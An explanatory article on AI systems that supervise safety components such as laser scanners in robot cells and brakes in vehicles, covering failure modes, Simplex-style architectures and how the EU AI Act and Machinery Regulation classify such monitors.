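# AI systems that supervise safety components in machinery and vehicles

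## What it means to perform a safety function and to supervise one

Machines and vehicles that can hurt people usually contain components that perform safety functions, which are functions meant to prevent or reduce a risk of harm. For example, a light curtain stops a press when a hand reaches in, and a brake holds a lift at its floor. The component that directly carries out a safety function is its performer.

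Performers sometimes fail, so many designs add a supervisor, a technical system that observes the performer in operation and reacts to signs that the performer is failing. A person can also do this, as a human supervisor. Most supervisors in service are simple devices, such as a timer, a comparator or a test pulse on a wire, but engineers now also build them from models trained on data. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a guidance page on the EU's AI Act, gives as one example of a safety function an AI system that uses sensors to supervise, in real time, a component that performs the safety function itself. The AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define "safety component", the legal term for such parts, differently, but the engineering distinction between performing and supervising is older than both laws and does not depend on them.

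### A scanner, a robot and a second system

For example, an industrial robot may swing heavy parts around a workstation that a worker sometimes enters, with a safety laser scanner mounted near the floor to guard the area around the arm. According to SICK's *microScan3* (2016), the operating manual for one such device, the scanner sends out pulses of infrared light and times their return to measure the distance to whatever reflected them. A rotating mirror sweeps the pulses across a fan of up to 275 degrees every 30 or 40 milliseconds. The installer defines a protective field within this fan, extending at most 4 or 5.5 metres depending on the model. When an object appears in the field, the scanner switches off a pair of safety outputs, and the machine's control system has to read that signal and stop the arm.

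Here the scanner performs the safety function. It receives reflected light, determines whether something is in the field, and acts by switching its outputs. A demand is an event that requires the safety function, such as the worker stepping in. The safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent or controlled, which for this robot is standstill. SICK's manual *sBot Stop* (2019) describes a package that combines a scanner with a light curtain and a safety controller. The light curtain triggers the first stop, and the scanner then keeps the arm still while anyone remains inside. SICK expects about one demand an hour on the scanner's function, or 8,760 a year.

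Suppose a forklift knocks the scanner so that its beams pass above the worker's legs. The scanner still measures distances, but it finds nothing in the field and leaves the robot running. To catch this, a supervisor has to judge whether the scanner would still act on a demand. The worker's position matters to the supervisor only as a way of testing the scanner. The supervisor might compare the scanner's distance readings with the known outline of the walls, or watch the cell through a camera and check that the scanner's outputs switch off whenever somebody walks in.

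The microScan3 already contains simple checks of this sort. It measures the dirt on its optics cover, shows a warning, and then switches off all safety outputs if the contamination grows too heavy. It can store a contour of its surroundings and switch off when the contour no longer matches, whether because vibration has shifted the device or because somebody has tampered with it. It also tests its outputs with pulses of at most 0.3 milliseconds, typically every 240 or 320 milliseconds. None of these checks requires machine learning, because each compares a measurement with a preset limit or expected pattern.

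A learned monitor, meaning a supervisor based on a model trained on data, would be worth adding only if it caught what such checks miss. In its advice on laser scanners, DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists reflectivity, distance to the object, temperature, ageing and component failure as possible causes of wrong readings. A model trained on recordings from healthy and degraded scanners might recognise combinations of these that no single threshold captures.

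However, even a very good supervisor of the scanner could not prevent every accident. SICK states that its scanners do not detect transparent objects, and it lists jumping over the scan plane as a foreseeable misuse. In both cases the scanner is working as designed, so a supervisor that checks only for scanner faults would have nothing to report.

### From warning to takeover

Supervisors differ in what they may do once they have found a problem. The weakest can only warn, with a lamp or a message, and a person has to respond. A stronger supervisor prevents the machine from starting until somebody has repaired the fault. A still stronger one can command a running machine into a safe state. The most powerful supervisors take over, either by directly controlling the component that performs the safety function or by handing its task to a backup. The European Commission gives examples that fit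 the last three powers: preventing a system from starting when its behaviour is abnormal, triggering a safe stop, and controlling another system that performs a safety function.

DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide to the machine-control standard ISO 13849-1, describes an architecture called Category 2, which separates performing a safety function from supervising it. A functional channel performs the safety function through an input, logic and an output. A test channel, which has its own output, checks the functional channel. Each test must either permit operation or, if it finds a fault, trigger a suitable reaction. The required reaction depends on the safety function's performance level, which ISO 13849-1 grades from a to e. At level d, the highest that Category 2 can reach, the test channel must bring about a safe state and hold it until somebody has removed the fault. Up to level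 c, a warning can be enough, but only where a safe state is not practicable.

DGUV's example of such a case is a final switch whose contacts have welded together. The test equipment detects that the switch will not open, but it cannot stop the machine if that switch is the only way to cut the power. A supervisor therefore needs a second path to the motor or the brake to stop the machine when the normal path has failed, however good its judgement is.

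DGUV requires that a test must not create a hazard itself, for instance by lengthening the response time. If the supervisor had to approve each of the scanner's stop signals before it reached the robot, it would delay every stop, including the correct ones.

### How each role fails

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to act on a demand. The definition from BSI (2023), the British standards body, is slightly wider and also includes failures that only make the function less likely to operate when needed. A scanner has failed dangerously if its outputs stay on no matter what enters the field. If it switches off for no reason, the failure is safe because the robot stops and nobody gets hurt.

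Good components that perform a safety function rarely fail dangerously. SICK gives the microScan3 scanner a mean probability of dangerous failure of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. At a constant rate, that is one dangerous failure in 12.5 million hours, or roughly 1,400 years of continuous operation, and a chance of about 1.4% over the device's 20-year mission time. But if people step in front of the scanner once an hour on average, someone will on average do so within an hour of such a failure, and the arm will still be moving unless another safeguard stops it.

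The supervisor's characteristic error is the missed detection: the performer fails and the supervisor raises no alarm. A supervisor that has lost the ability to detect anything harms nobody as long as the scanner works. If *F* stands for a dangerous failure of the performer and *M* for a missed detection, the probability that a demand finds the person unprotected is

P(*F* and *M*) = P(*F*) × P(*M* given *F*).

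*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a design for autonomous vehicles in which a verifiable safety layer supervises a machine-learning layer. In its basic model, faults in the learned layer reach the rest of the vehicle only if both layers are faulty. The probability of this is the probability that the learned layer is faulty, multiplied by the probability that the safety layer is also faulty when the learned layer is. A single cause that disables both layers (a common-cause failure) can push the second probability close to one. The calculation also covers only the parts that the supervisor can do something about. The model assumes that the brakes work, since a correct command to stop is useless without them.

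A supervisor can stay broken unnoticed because its failure does no immediate harm. Suppose the monitor on the robot cell stops working in March. The scanner still stops the arm, and the monitor raises no alarms, so to the operators it looks like a working monitor that has found nothing wrong. The March failure matters only when the scanner fails in September. A fault like this, which causes no harm alone and stays unnoticed until a second fault occurs, is called a latent fault. DGUV likewise notes that test equipment can fail undetected before the functional channel does. Losing the test equipment lowers the reliability of the whole system, but only slightly at first.

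The supervisor is therefore a necessary part of the design and must meet quality requirements of its own. For the simplified calculation in Category 2, DGUV requires that the test channel's mean time to dangerous failure be at least half that of the functional channel. Tests must also run at least 100 times as often as demands on the safety function, or 25 times as an exception. A function with one demand an hour would normally need a test at least every 36 seconds. Alternatively, the test can run at the moment of the demand if the machine can detect the fault and stop before the person reaches the hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of the standard, classifies monitoring systems used for diagnostics as safety-related parts of the control system.

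The opposite error is a false alarm, where the supervisor raises an alarm or intervenes although the performer is working. In the robot cell, this reduces availability because the arm and production stop until someone resets the system. False alarms can also reduce safety, since people who lose an hour a day to needless stops have a reason to bypass whatever causes them. The 2023 edition of the standard has a subclause on minimising the motivation to defeat safety functions.

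In some settings a false alarm is itself a hazard, because stopping is dangerous. Unlike a robot arm, which has an obvious safe state, a car at motorway speed has to be steered to one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, reviewed supervisors for systems that interpret camera images and other sensor data. They found that when such a supervisor raises an alarm, the default reaction is often emergency braking or a return of control to a human driver. Braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and a handover can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction.

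The two states of the performer and the two responses of the supervisor give four combinations:

| | Supervisor stays silent | Supervisor alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Performer works** | Normal operation. A broken supervisor looks the same. | False alarm. Lost availability, and a new hazard where stopping is dangerous. |
| **Performer has failed dangerously** | Missed detection. The next demand finds no protection. | Detected failure. Harm is avoided if the reaction is strong and fast enough. |

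"Failed" in the table is hard to define when the performer is a learned perception system, because such systems make small mistakes all the time. Ferreira and colleagues contrast mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may not change the vehicle's behaviour at all, with missing a pedestrian crossing the road. Only the second mistake belongs in the bottom row. A supervisor that flags every classification error would look accurate on a test set but would raise many unnecessary alarms on the road.

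*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures of these outcomes: safety gain, which compares the safety of the system with and without the monitor; residual hazard, the danger that remains with the monitor in place; and availability cost, the performance lost because of the monitor. If the underlying safety scores run from 0 to 1, safety gain runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the monitor makes the system less safe. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this framework to a monitor for a vehicle's perception, with a penalty for each error the monitor missed and a loss of availability for each unnecessary intervention.

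### Simple supervisors and learned ones

AI can be either the performer or the supervisor. In one arrangement, a simple supervisor monitors a performer that uses machine learning. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes as having three parts. An advanced controller, typically a machine-learning system, drives well but is hard to verify. A baseline controller follows rules simple enough to verify, but gives less priority to comfort and progress. A decision module switches between them based on the state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

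The appeal of using a monitor is largely economic. Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, and the work required rises steeply with the level. In *SafeDSE*, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) cite an expert estimate that moving from level 2 to level 3 may double the cost of development. They also cite Koopman and Wagner's earlier explanation of how a monitor built to a high level allows a component built to a low level to perform a high-level function. The expensive work then goes into the monitor, which saves money only if the monitor is small. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), current approaches rest on the assumption that engineers can develop and assure a monitor for much less cost and effort than the complex function it supervises.

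Perception is difficult to supervise with a conventional monitor. A laser can measure the distance to an obstacle, and for a slow platform in a factory it may be enough to compare this with the braking distance. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the laser signal alone does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. Raw camera pixels do not solve the problem without a model to interpret them. Designers therefore use a learned monitor, which may supervise a learned performer such as a pedestrian detector or a conventional one such as the laser scanner. When the performer is conventional, the supervisor becomes the harder part to verify, which reverses the usual advantage of supervision.

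The scanner's manufacturer, SICK, lists many of the faults to expect in a table of codes, including short circuits, out-of-range temperatures and invalid input signals. Nobody can write an equivalent table for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from examples and no specification marks where it stops being reliable. Rare conditions are scarce in the training data, and the model can return a wrong answer with high confidence on an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data. If a particular kind of scanner fault was missing from that data, a learned monitor may therefore classify the faulty scanner as healthy, and the robot keeps moving.

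## The European Union's rules for AI that supervises a safety component

The maker of a monitor like this must determine whether it counts as a safety component before selling it in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy. The scanner in the robot cell clearly has a safety function, but the monitor's status is less obvious because it only supervises the scanner.

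The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) lists safety functions in two groups. The preventive group includes supervising another system that performs a safety function, and the mitigation group includes controlling such a system and triggering a safe stop. The list does not require the supervised component to use AI, so it could be a conventional laser scanner. The supervisor does not need the power to act either, because the list also includes AI systems that detect worn safety-related parts, and these might only send a message to the maintenance team. The AI Act covers only systems that infer their outputs, so it excludes simple checks inside a scanner that use a fixed threshold chosen by an engineer, such as a limit on how dirty its cover may get.

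The guidelines are still a draft. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), a newsletter issue, the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but no final version seemed to be out in early December. The draft still includes the supervision example, which the European Commission repeats on its help pages for the AI Act. The draft's opening chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding, even after adoption, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines will probably still influence the national authorities that enforce the Act.

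### Two ways to qualify

Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it either fulfils a safety function (the purpose test) or its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property (the endangerment test). The purpose test depends on what the provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, intends the system to do.

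The Act did not define "safety function" until July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a definition with effect from 27 July. A component now has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The legislators explain in recital 7 of the preamble that the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

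That changes little for AI supervisors, although it sounds like a narrowing. The Commission based its draft on the old text but had already interpreted "safety function" in almost the same words as the new one. The supervision example therefore relies on an interpretation that has since become law.

The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6. Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not make an AI system high-risk if the product needs that assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference. For example, a wireless sensor containing a learned model would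 not become high-risk just because its radio needs an outside assessment.

Article 6(1b) does not mention property, although Article 3(14) does. If a monitor serves only production, and its failure could wreck a gearbox but not injure anyone, the exclusion in Article 6(1a) probably applies, and nothing in Article 6(1b) clearly overrides it.

The European Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard. Its examples include an AI system that puts a product into an unsafe state, makes it "remain" in one, or prevents a protective response. The word "remain" matters for supervisors. If a robot's scanner fails and the monitor does not notice, the monitor has not caused the failure, but the robot remains in a state in which it can hit someone. The Commission also counts false negatives, false positives, gradual drift and late outputs as malfunctions. However, it requires the danger to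 be real in the context of the product, not just theoretically possible.

### Three monitors for the same scanner

A company might sell three products to the owner of the robot cell. All three use a learned model and receive the scanner's data.

The first is a *fault monitor*, which the company sells to detect dangerous failures of the scanner. It easily passes the purpose test because it is meant to reduce the risk that a worker walks into the cell while the scanner cannot detect anyone, and it matches the Commission's example almost exactly. The monitor passes whether it can stop the robot or only give a warning.

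It is harder to say whether the fault monitor would also pass the endangerment test. A broken monitor does no harm while the scanner works, and at the failure rate SICK gives for its scanner, the chance that the scanner fails dangerously during a year with a broken monitor is about 0.07%. A manufacturer could argue that the Commission meant to exclude such theoretical possibilities. But the monitor can also malfunction by giving a false negative, which can happen only when the scanner has already failed and the robot is running without protection.

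The Commission's phrase "an increase in hazard" leaves the baseline for comparison unclear. If the scanner meets its required safety level on its own and the monitor is an optional extra, losing the monitor returns the cell to a condition the designer had already accepted as safe. But if the designer relied on the monitor in calculating the cell's safety, losing it leaves the cell below the required level. The choice of baseline does not matter for the fault monitor, which already qualifies through its purpose, but it matters for the next product.

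The *uptime monitor* predicts when the scanner's cover will become so dirty that the scanner switches off, so that someone can clean the cover during a planned break. The company sells the monitor only to reduce downtime, so it does not meet the purpose test, and it fits the description in Article 6(1a) well. If the monitor only reads data and the scanner keeps its own contamination check, a wrong prediction only reduces production, and the monitor is not a safety component.

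This could change if the company's manual advised the factory to replace a technician's monthly scanner inspections with the monitor's predictions. A factory that followed this advice would rely on the monitor to find scanner faults that the technician used to find, such as a slipped bracket. A missed fault could leave the robot unguarded for months, and Article 6(1b) would probably apply. The manual might also affect the purpose test. A provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials, so an uptime monitor could legally count as a fault monitor if its brochure promises fewer accidents.

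The third product is a *stop filter*. It sits between the scanner and the robot and blocks stop commands that it judges to be false, for example when a scrap of packaging drifts through the protective field. The company markets it as a way to raise output. The Commission's list includes controlling another system that performs a safety function, but it covers only functions whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risk. The stop filter's purpose is to reduce interruptions, so it formally fails the purpose test.

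The filter meets the endangerment test more clearly than either of the others. If it mistakes a worker for packaging, it blocks a correct stop command from the scanner, and the arm keeps moving towards the worker even if nothing else has failed. In the Commission's terms, the filter prevents a protective response, and the commercial reason for selling it is irrelevant.

In the Commission's similar examples for gas heating, an AI system that optimises combustion in a boiler is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or an explosion, even though its purpose is efficiency. A system that only schedules the heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a high bill. Providers have a good deal of control over the purpose test, since they write the documents that decide it, but less over the endangerment test, for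 which the Commission points to the system's architecture and an analysis of its failure modes and their effects.

### The Machinery Regulation's narrower term

The robot cell also falls under the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The Regulation has its own definition of "safety component", and a supervisor can meet one definition without meeting the other.

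| | AI Act, Article 3(14) | Machinery Regulation, Article 3(3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety purpose and endangerment** | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
| **What is in danger** | Persons or property | Persons |
| **How the component reaches the market** | Built in or sold separately | Sold separately |
| **Place in the machine** | No restriction | The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place |

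The conditions about sale and the component's place in the machine come from the history of the term. In machinery law, the term covers parts such as light curtains and emergency-stop devices, which one company sells and another fits. Such a part needs its own paperwork because its maker may never see the finished machine. A protective device that a manufacturer builds into its own machine and does not sell separately needs no separate status, because the manufacturer already has to assess the whole machine.

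If a software company sells the fault monitor for use with other companies' scanners, the monitor may therefore meet both definitions. The Machinery Regulation explicitly covers digital components and software, and the robot can run without the monitor. If the robot's manufacturer writes the same monitor and ships it only inside its own controller, the monitor is a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

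A monitor can also fall outside the narrower definition because the machine depends on it. For example, a single learned model might estimate the load on the robot's joints, use the estimate to control the motors, and raise an alarm if the brakes seem to be slipping. The robot cannot move without this model, and no ordinary component could replace it. The model still qualifies under the AI Act because its alarm has a safety purpose.

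The stop filter does not meet the Machinery Regulation's narrower definition either. It is the most dangerous of the three products, but the definition also requires a safety purpose, which the filter lacks. Machinery law still applies, because the filter changes the cell's control system, and whoever builds or substantially modifies the cell must show that the whole control system is safe.

The European Commission decides whether an AI system is high-risk using only the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which it treats as independent of the definitions in product laws. Legislators took the same approach when they amended the Machinery Regulation in 2026. New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will apply to safety components as the AI Act defines them, while the rest of the regulation keeps its own definition, so engineers will have to check which meaning applies in each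 place.

### When an outside body has to look

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product containing it, or the AI system if it is itself the product, must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. In a conformity assessment, a manufacturer demonstrates that a product meets the legal requirements. A third-party assessment also involves an outside organisation called a notified body.

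The Machinery Regulation sorts products into three groups with different rules for assessing conformity. For the categories in Part A of its Annex I, the manufacturer must always involve a notified body. It can submit a design for type examination, have its full quality system approved, or have a single unit verified. For the categories in Part B, the manufacturer may do the assessment alone if it follows harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has referenced in the EU's Official Journal) that cover all the relevant requirements. For machinery on neither list, the manufacturer always does the assessment alone.

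Part B includes protective devices that detect people, such as the scanner. In the Commission's view, a product in this category "requires" a third-party assessment even if its maker can avoid the notified body, because the law subjects the whole category to enhanced scrutiny and following mandatory standards is an equivalent form of scrutiny. The Commission relies partly on a recital in the EU's new toy safety regulation, which says that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. The European Parliament and Council have since confirmed the Commission's view that an AI system's high-risk status does not force the manufacturer to use a notified body where product law offers another route.

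Whether the monitor is high-risk therefore depends on which product it belongs to. If the scanner's manufacturer builds a learned fault monitor into the scanner, the product is a Part B device and the monitor is high-risk on the Commission's reading. If the monitor is in the robot's controller, the product is an industrial robot, which neither part of Annex I lists as such. The outcome then depends on two Part A categories that concern machine learning.

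One category covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The other covers machinery with embedded systems of this kind that have not been sold separately, and it requires outside assessment only of those systems. Together they could cover both a monitor sold by a software company and one built into a robot's controller. The word "ensuring" leaves some doubt about whether supervisors are included, because a monitor helps to ensure a safety function without performing it, but the ordinary meaning seems wide enough to include them.

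"Self-evolving" is harder to interpret. Engineers usually train a model, freeze its parameters, test it and install the same version in every unit, so the model does not learn after installation. On a narrow reading, such a model is not self-evolving, and the category covers only models that keep changing in service.

The narrow reading fits the ordinary sense of the words and the regulation's requirement that manufacturers consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after sale. The drafting history also supports it. The Commission's 2021 proposal referred to AI systems that ensure safety functions, and the legislators replaced this with the longer phrase. The original wording would already have covered every trained model, so the change suggests that they wanted a narrower scope.

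On the broad reading, a trained model's behaviour "evolves" during training because it emerges from data rather than a programmer's specification. The best argument for this reading is that the regulation's reasons for outside assessment include dependence on data and opacity, and a frozen model has both. It can fail on an unfamiliar scanner fault just as a model still in training can. Freezing helps with testing because engineers test the same model that runs, but it does not help them identify inputs missing from the test. A narrow reading would also leave the category nearly empty, because few manufacturers would let a safety function modify itself in the field.

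The wording seems to favour the narrow reading, while the purpose seems to favour the broad one. On the broad reading, a frozen fault monitor in a robot's controller is high-risk and a notified body must examine it. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer assesses it without a notified body, and it may not be high-risk under the AI Act, although it matches the Commission's example of a safety function. The software company's version might still come under Part B, which includes logic units that ensure safety functions, but a monitor that only sends warnings fits that description poorly.

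### Machinery moves to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act, which is separate from Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, lists the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. It has two sections. For products covered by the laws in Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly, including those on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For products covered by the laws in Section B, the Act determines whether a system is high-risk but leaves nearly all the requirements to the product law.

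The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to recital 42, the European Parliament and Council made this change because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap and AI-enabled machinery needed simpler rules. The robot's fault monitor can still be classed as high-risk, but its maker's resulting duties will come from the Machinery Regulation.

The Commission has yet to write most of those duties. It must do so in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which will add health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

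Article 26 of the AI Act is missing from that list. It requires businesses that use high-risk systems to take steps such as assigning competent people to oversee them and telling workers before introducing them at a workplace. Article 26 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the delegated acts need not reproduce it. A factory that installs a learned monitor will still have duties under workplace safety law.

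The amended Article 2(2) also has a small drafting gap. For Section B products, it keeps Article 6(1) in force but does not mention the new Articles 6(1a) to 6(1c). Read literally, this means the exclusion for performance tools and its override would not apply to machinery. Legislators can hardly have intended this, since those paragraphs explain terms that Article 6(1) uses, and a court would probably read them together.

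Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue from a trade union perspective that the move leaves safeguards uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift with AI-based emergency braking that fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

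Their complaint about timing is only partly convincing. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for Section A products to 2 August 2028, so the forklift's maker would have had the same two years if machinery had stayed in Section A. The greater risk is that the delegated acts come late or weaken the requirements, because machinery would then have no directly applicable rules to fall back on. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. Manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards.

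The Machinery Regulation will also fill part of the gap before 2028. From January 2027 it will require control systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must make it possible to keep this data for a year. Investigators could use this data after an accident like the one with the forklift. But the forklift's braking model is almost certainly frozen, so the requirement would help only if "self-evolving" covers frozen models, which is disputed.

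Lifts stayed in Section A, so from 2 August 2028 the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to a learned monitor that checks whether a lift's brake still holds. A nearly identical monitor on a robot's brake will be subject to whatever the Commission has put into the Machinery Regulation by then. A lift monitor may benefit from a transitional rule. If at least one unit of the same type and model is lawfully on the market before that date, the provider can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The legislators do not say whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

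### Motor vehicles and type approval

Cars have been in Section B from the start. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in the EU, a national authority has to approve it under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, usually after tests by a designated technical service. The technical requirements for this procedure, called type approval, come from EU legislation and UN regulations. They cover brakes, steering, automated driving and much else.

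The European Commission uses lane assistance as an example of a vehicle system that can pass the endangerment test. Unexpected steering could cause a collision, even though a provider may market the system as a comfort feature. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor that can override the steering or the brakes. A learned monitor that checks a brake controller for dangerous faults would pass the purpose test as well. In both cases, the system is classified under the AI Act, but the duties come from type-approval law.

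The AI Act is tied more loosely to vehicle law than to machinery law. When the Commission adopts certain further rules on vehicle approval or vehicle safety that concern AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account". It has no deadline for doing so, whereas for machinery it must adopt rules by a fixed date, and those rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements. The provisions that tie vehicle law to the AI Act have applied since 27 July 2026, but they direct the Commission and place no new duty on carmakers.

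Vehicle supervisors are still regulated. The UN rules on brakes, for instance, already require manufacturers of complex electronic systems to explain their safety concept to the approval authority, including how the system reacts to its own failures. These rules require evidence about the whole function, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by describing its monitor as a convenience. They contain much less on matters specific to trained models, such as whether the training data included the faults the monitor has to recognise.

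The Omnibus offers one way to gather such evidence. Its new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products, which include vehicles and now machinery, if they first adopt a framework of detailed rules and notify the Commission of it.

### Should monitoring count?

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the high-risk rules. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, says the Commission resisted pressure for an expansive reading and kept most smart-home appliances out of the high-risk category. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, concludes that the draft significantly broadens the practical scope of the rules. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing on AI in machines and robots, say the guidelines create no new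 obligations and only clarify how existing ones apply.

SRD's description is the better fit for supervisors. A thermostat that learns a household's routine was never likely to count as a safety component. The Commission classified a monitor that only observes a scanner as a safety component, though it could plausibly have decided otherwise.

There is a reasonable case for leaving a supervising AI system out of the high-risk category. A manufacturer whose scanner already meets every requirement has none of the duties of a high-risk AI provider, but it may take them on if it adds a learned monitor that catches a few more faults. The rule could therefore discourage an improvement in safety. This argument is strongest for a monitor that can only warn and that nobody relies on.

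A monitor that cannot stop the machine still tends to become part of the protection, whatever its original sales documents claimed. After a year without an alarm, a maintenance manager has a reason to inspect the scanner less often, and a designer has a reason to choose a cheaper scanner for the next cell. If the law covered only monitors that can stop a machine, nobody would have had to check whether this one detects anything.

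Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing "safety component" any further could push systems such as AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The 2026 wording does not do this, since emergency braking has an obvious safety purpose and its failure endangers people. A further narrowing would be more likely to exclude a supervisor. If legislators dropped the endangerment test, the forklift's brake would still qualify because of its purpose, but the stop filter would not.

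The purpose test also gives companies an incentive to describe a fault monitor as an uptime monitor, since that description costs them less and the two may use the same sensors and even the same model. Article 6(1b) limits this tactic, but an authority that wants to apply it has to show that the monitor's failure would endanger someone. The authority therefore needs to know how the cell works, who takes the absence of an alert to mean that the scanner is working, and what else would detect a broken scanner.

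## A robot cell: AI that stops the robot and AI that checks the scanner

An engineer could put a trained model in either of two places in the robot cell. In the *camera cell*, a camera with a trained model looks for people and stops the robot when somebody comes too close. In the *scanner cell*, a conventional laser scanner stops the robot, and a trained model checks that the scanner still works. The two designs could use the same camera, but the model in the camera cell has to be right every time somebody walks in, while the model in the scanner cell matters only once the scanner has failed. This difference affects how fast each model must be and how much testing it needs.

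### AI person detection on the market

Few certificates exist for AI that performs the camera's function because engineers cannot prove the safety of a learned model with classical methods, according to Beckers (2025) in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article from DGUV's research institute IFA. A tiny change in conditions can sometimes change the model's decision, and nobody can test every situation in which it will operate. Beckers recommends using AI in assistance functions for now. These formally contribute nothing to the required risk reduction, so a manufacturer can add them only to a machine whose other safeguards are already sufficient.

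German test bodies do certify such functions. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* reports that the company's camera for construction and agricultural machines received a certificate in March 2025 after a test by BG BAU, the accident insurer for the building trade. The current version of that test, in DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), requires the system to detect a person within 300 milliseconds and give a warning, but not to stop the machine.

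Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a certificate for an AI camera sensor that stops the machine. The company calls it the first of its kind in the world. The certificate is for safety integrity level 1, the lowest of four levels in the general functional-safety standard EN 61508. That level allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the limit for performance level d, a common target for robot cells.

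Some 3D cameras have reached higher levels by measuring distance. SICK's safeVisionary2 times the return of light, much as the scanner does, and Robotics & Automation News (2023) describes it as suitable for applications at level c. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that Sensory Robotics' SR-1, a safety system for robots without fences, has achieved level d with 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. According to the article, the SR-1 has "a smart control system that understands its surroundings", but it is unclear whether a trained model decides when to stop.

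To address this gap, Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has built PROTECT, a prototype that combines AI with rule-based detection. It slows a robot when a person approaches but lets the robot run at full speed near an automated vehicle. In the institute's paper *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) still see technical and legislative obstacles to using AI in safety-critical settings.

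The scanner cell is easier to build under these conditions. If the scanner meets the required level alone, the manufacturer can add a learned monitor on the same principle as an assistance function. The monitor must not create new hazards and may still be high-risk under the AI Act, but the cell's safety calculation does not depend on it. In the camera cell, the model is the safeguard, so the safety calculation must include it.

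### Response time and distance

A protective device has to detect people far enough from the robot for the arm to stop before they reach it. ISO published the current edition of the standard for this distance, ISO 13855, in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety controls, the minimum distance is

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D* + *Z*.

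*K* is the speed of approach: 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. *T* is the total time until the machine stops, including the response time of the safety devices, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. *D* allows for how far somebody can reach past the protective device, and *Z* allows for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

Suppose the scanner and its controller respond in 150 milliseconds and the arm needs another 350 to stop. *T* is then half a second. A walking person covers 800 mm in that time, and the designer adds *D* and *Z* to that distance. If a camera replaces the scanner and takes 100 milliseconds longer to compute its result, the distance grows by 1.6 m/s × 0.1 s = 160 mm. LUIS Technology gives a latency of less than 120 milliseconds for its AI camera, during which a person walks less than 192 mm. In the maximum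 of 300 milliseconds allowed in DGUV Test's principles, a person would walk 480 mm.

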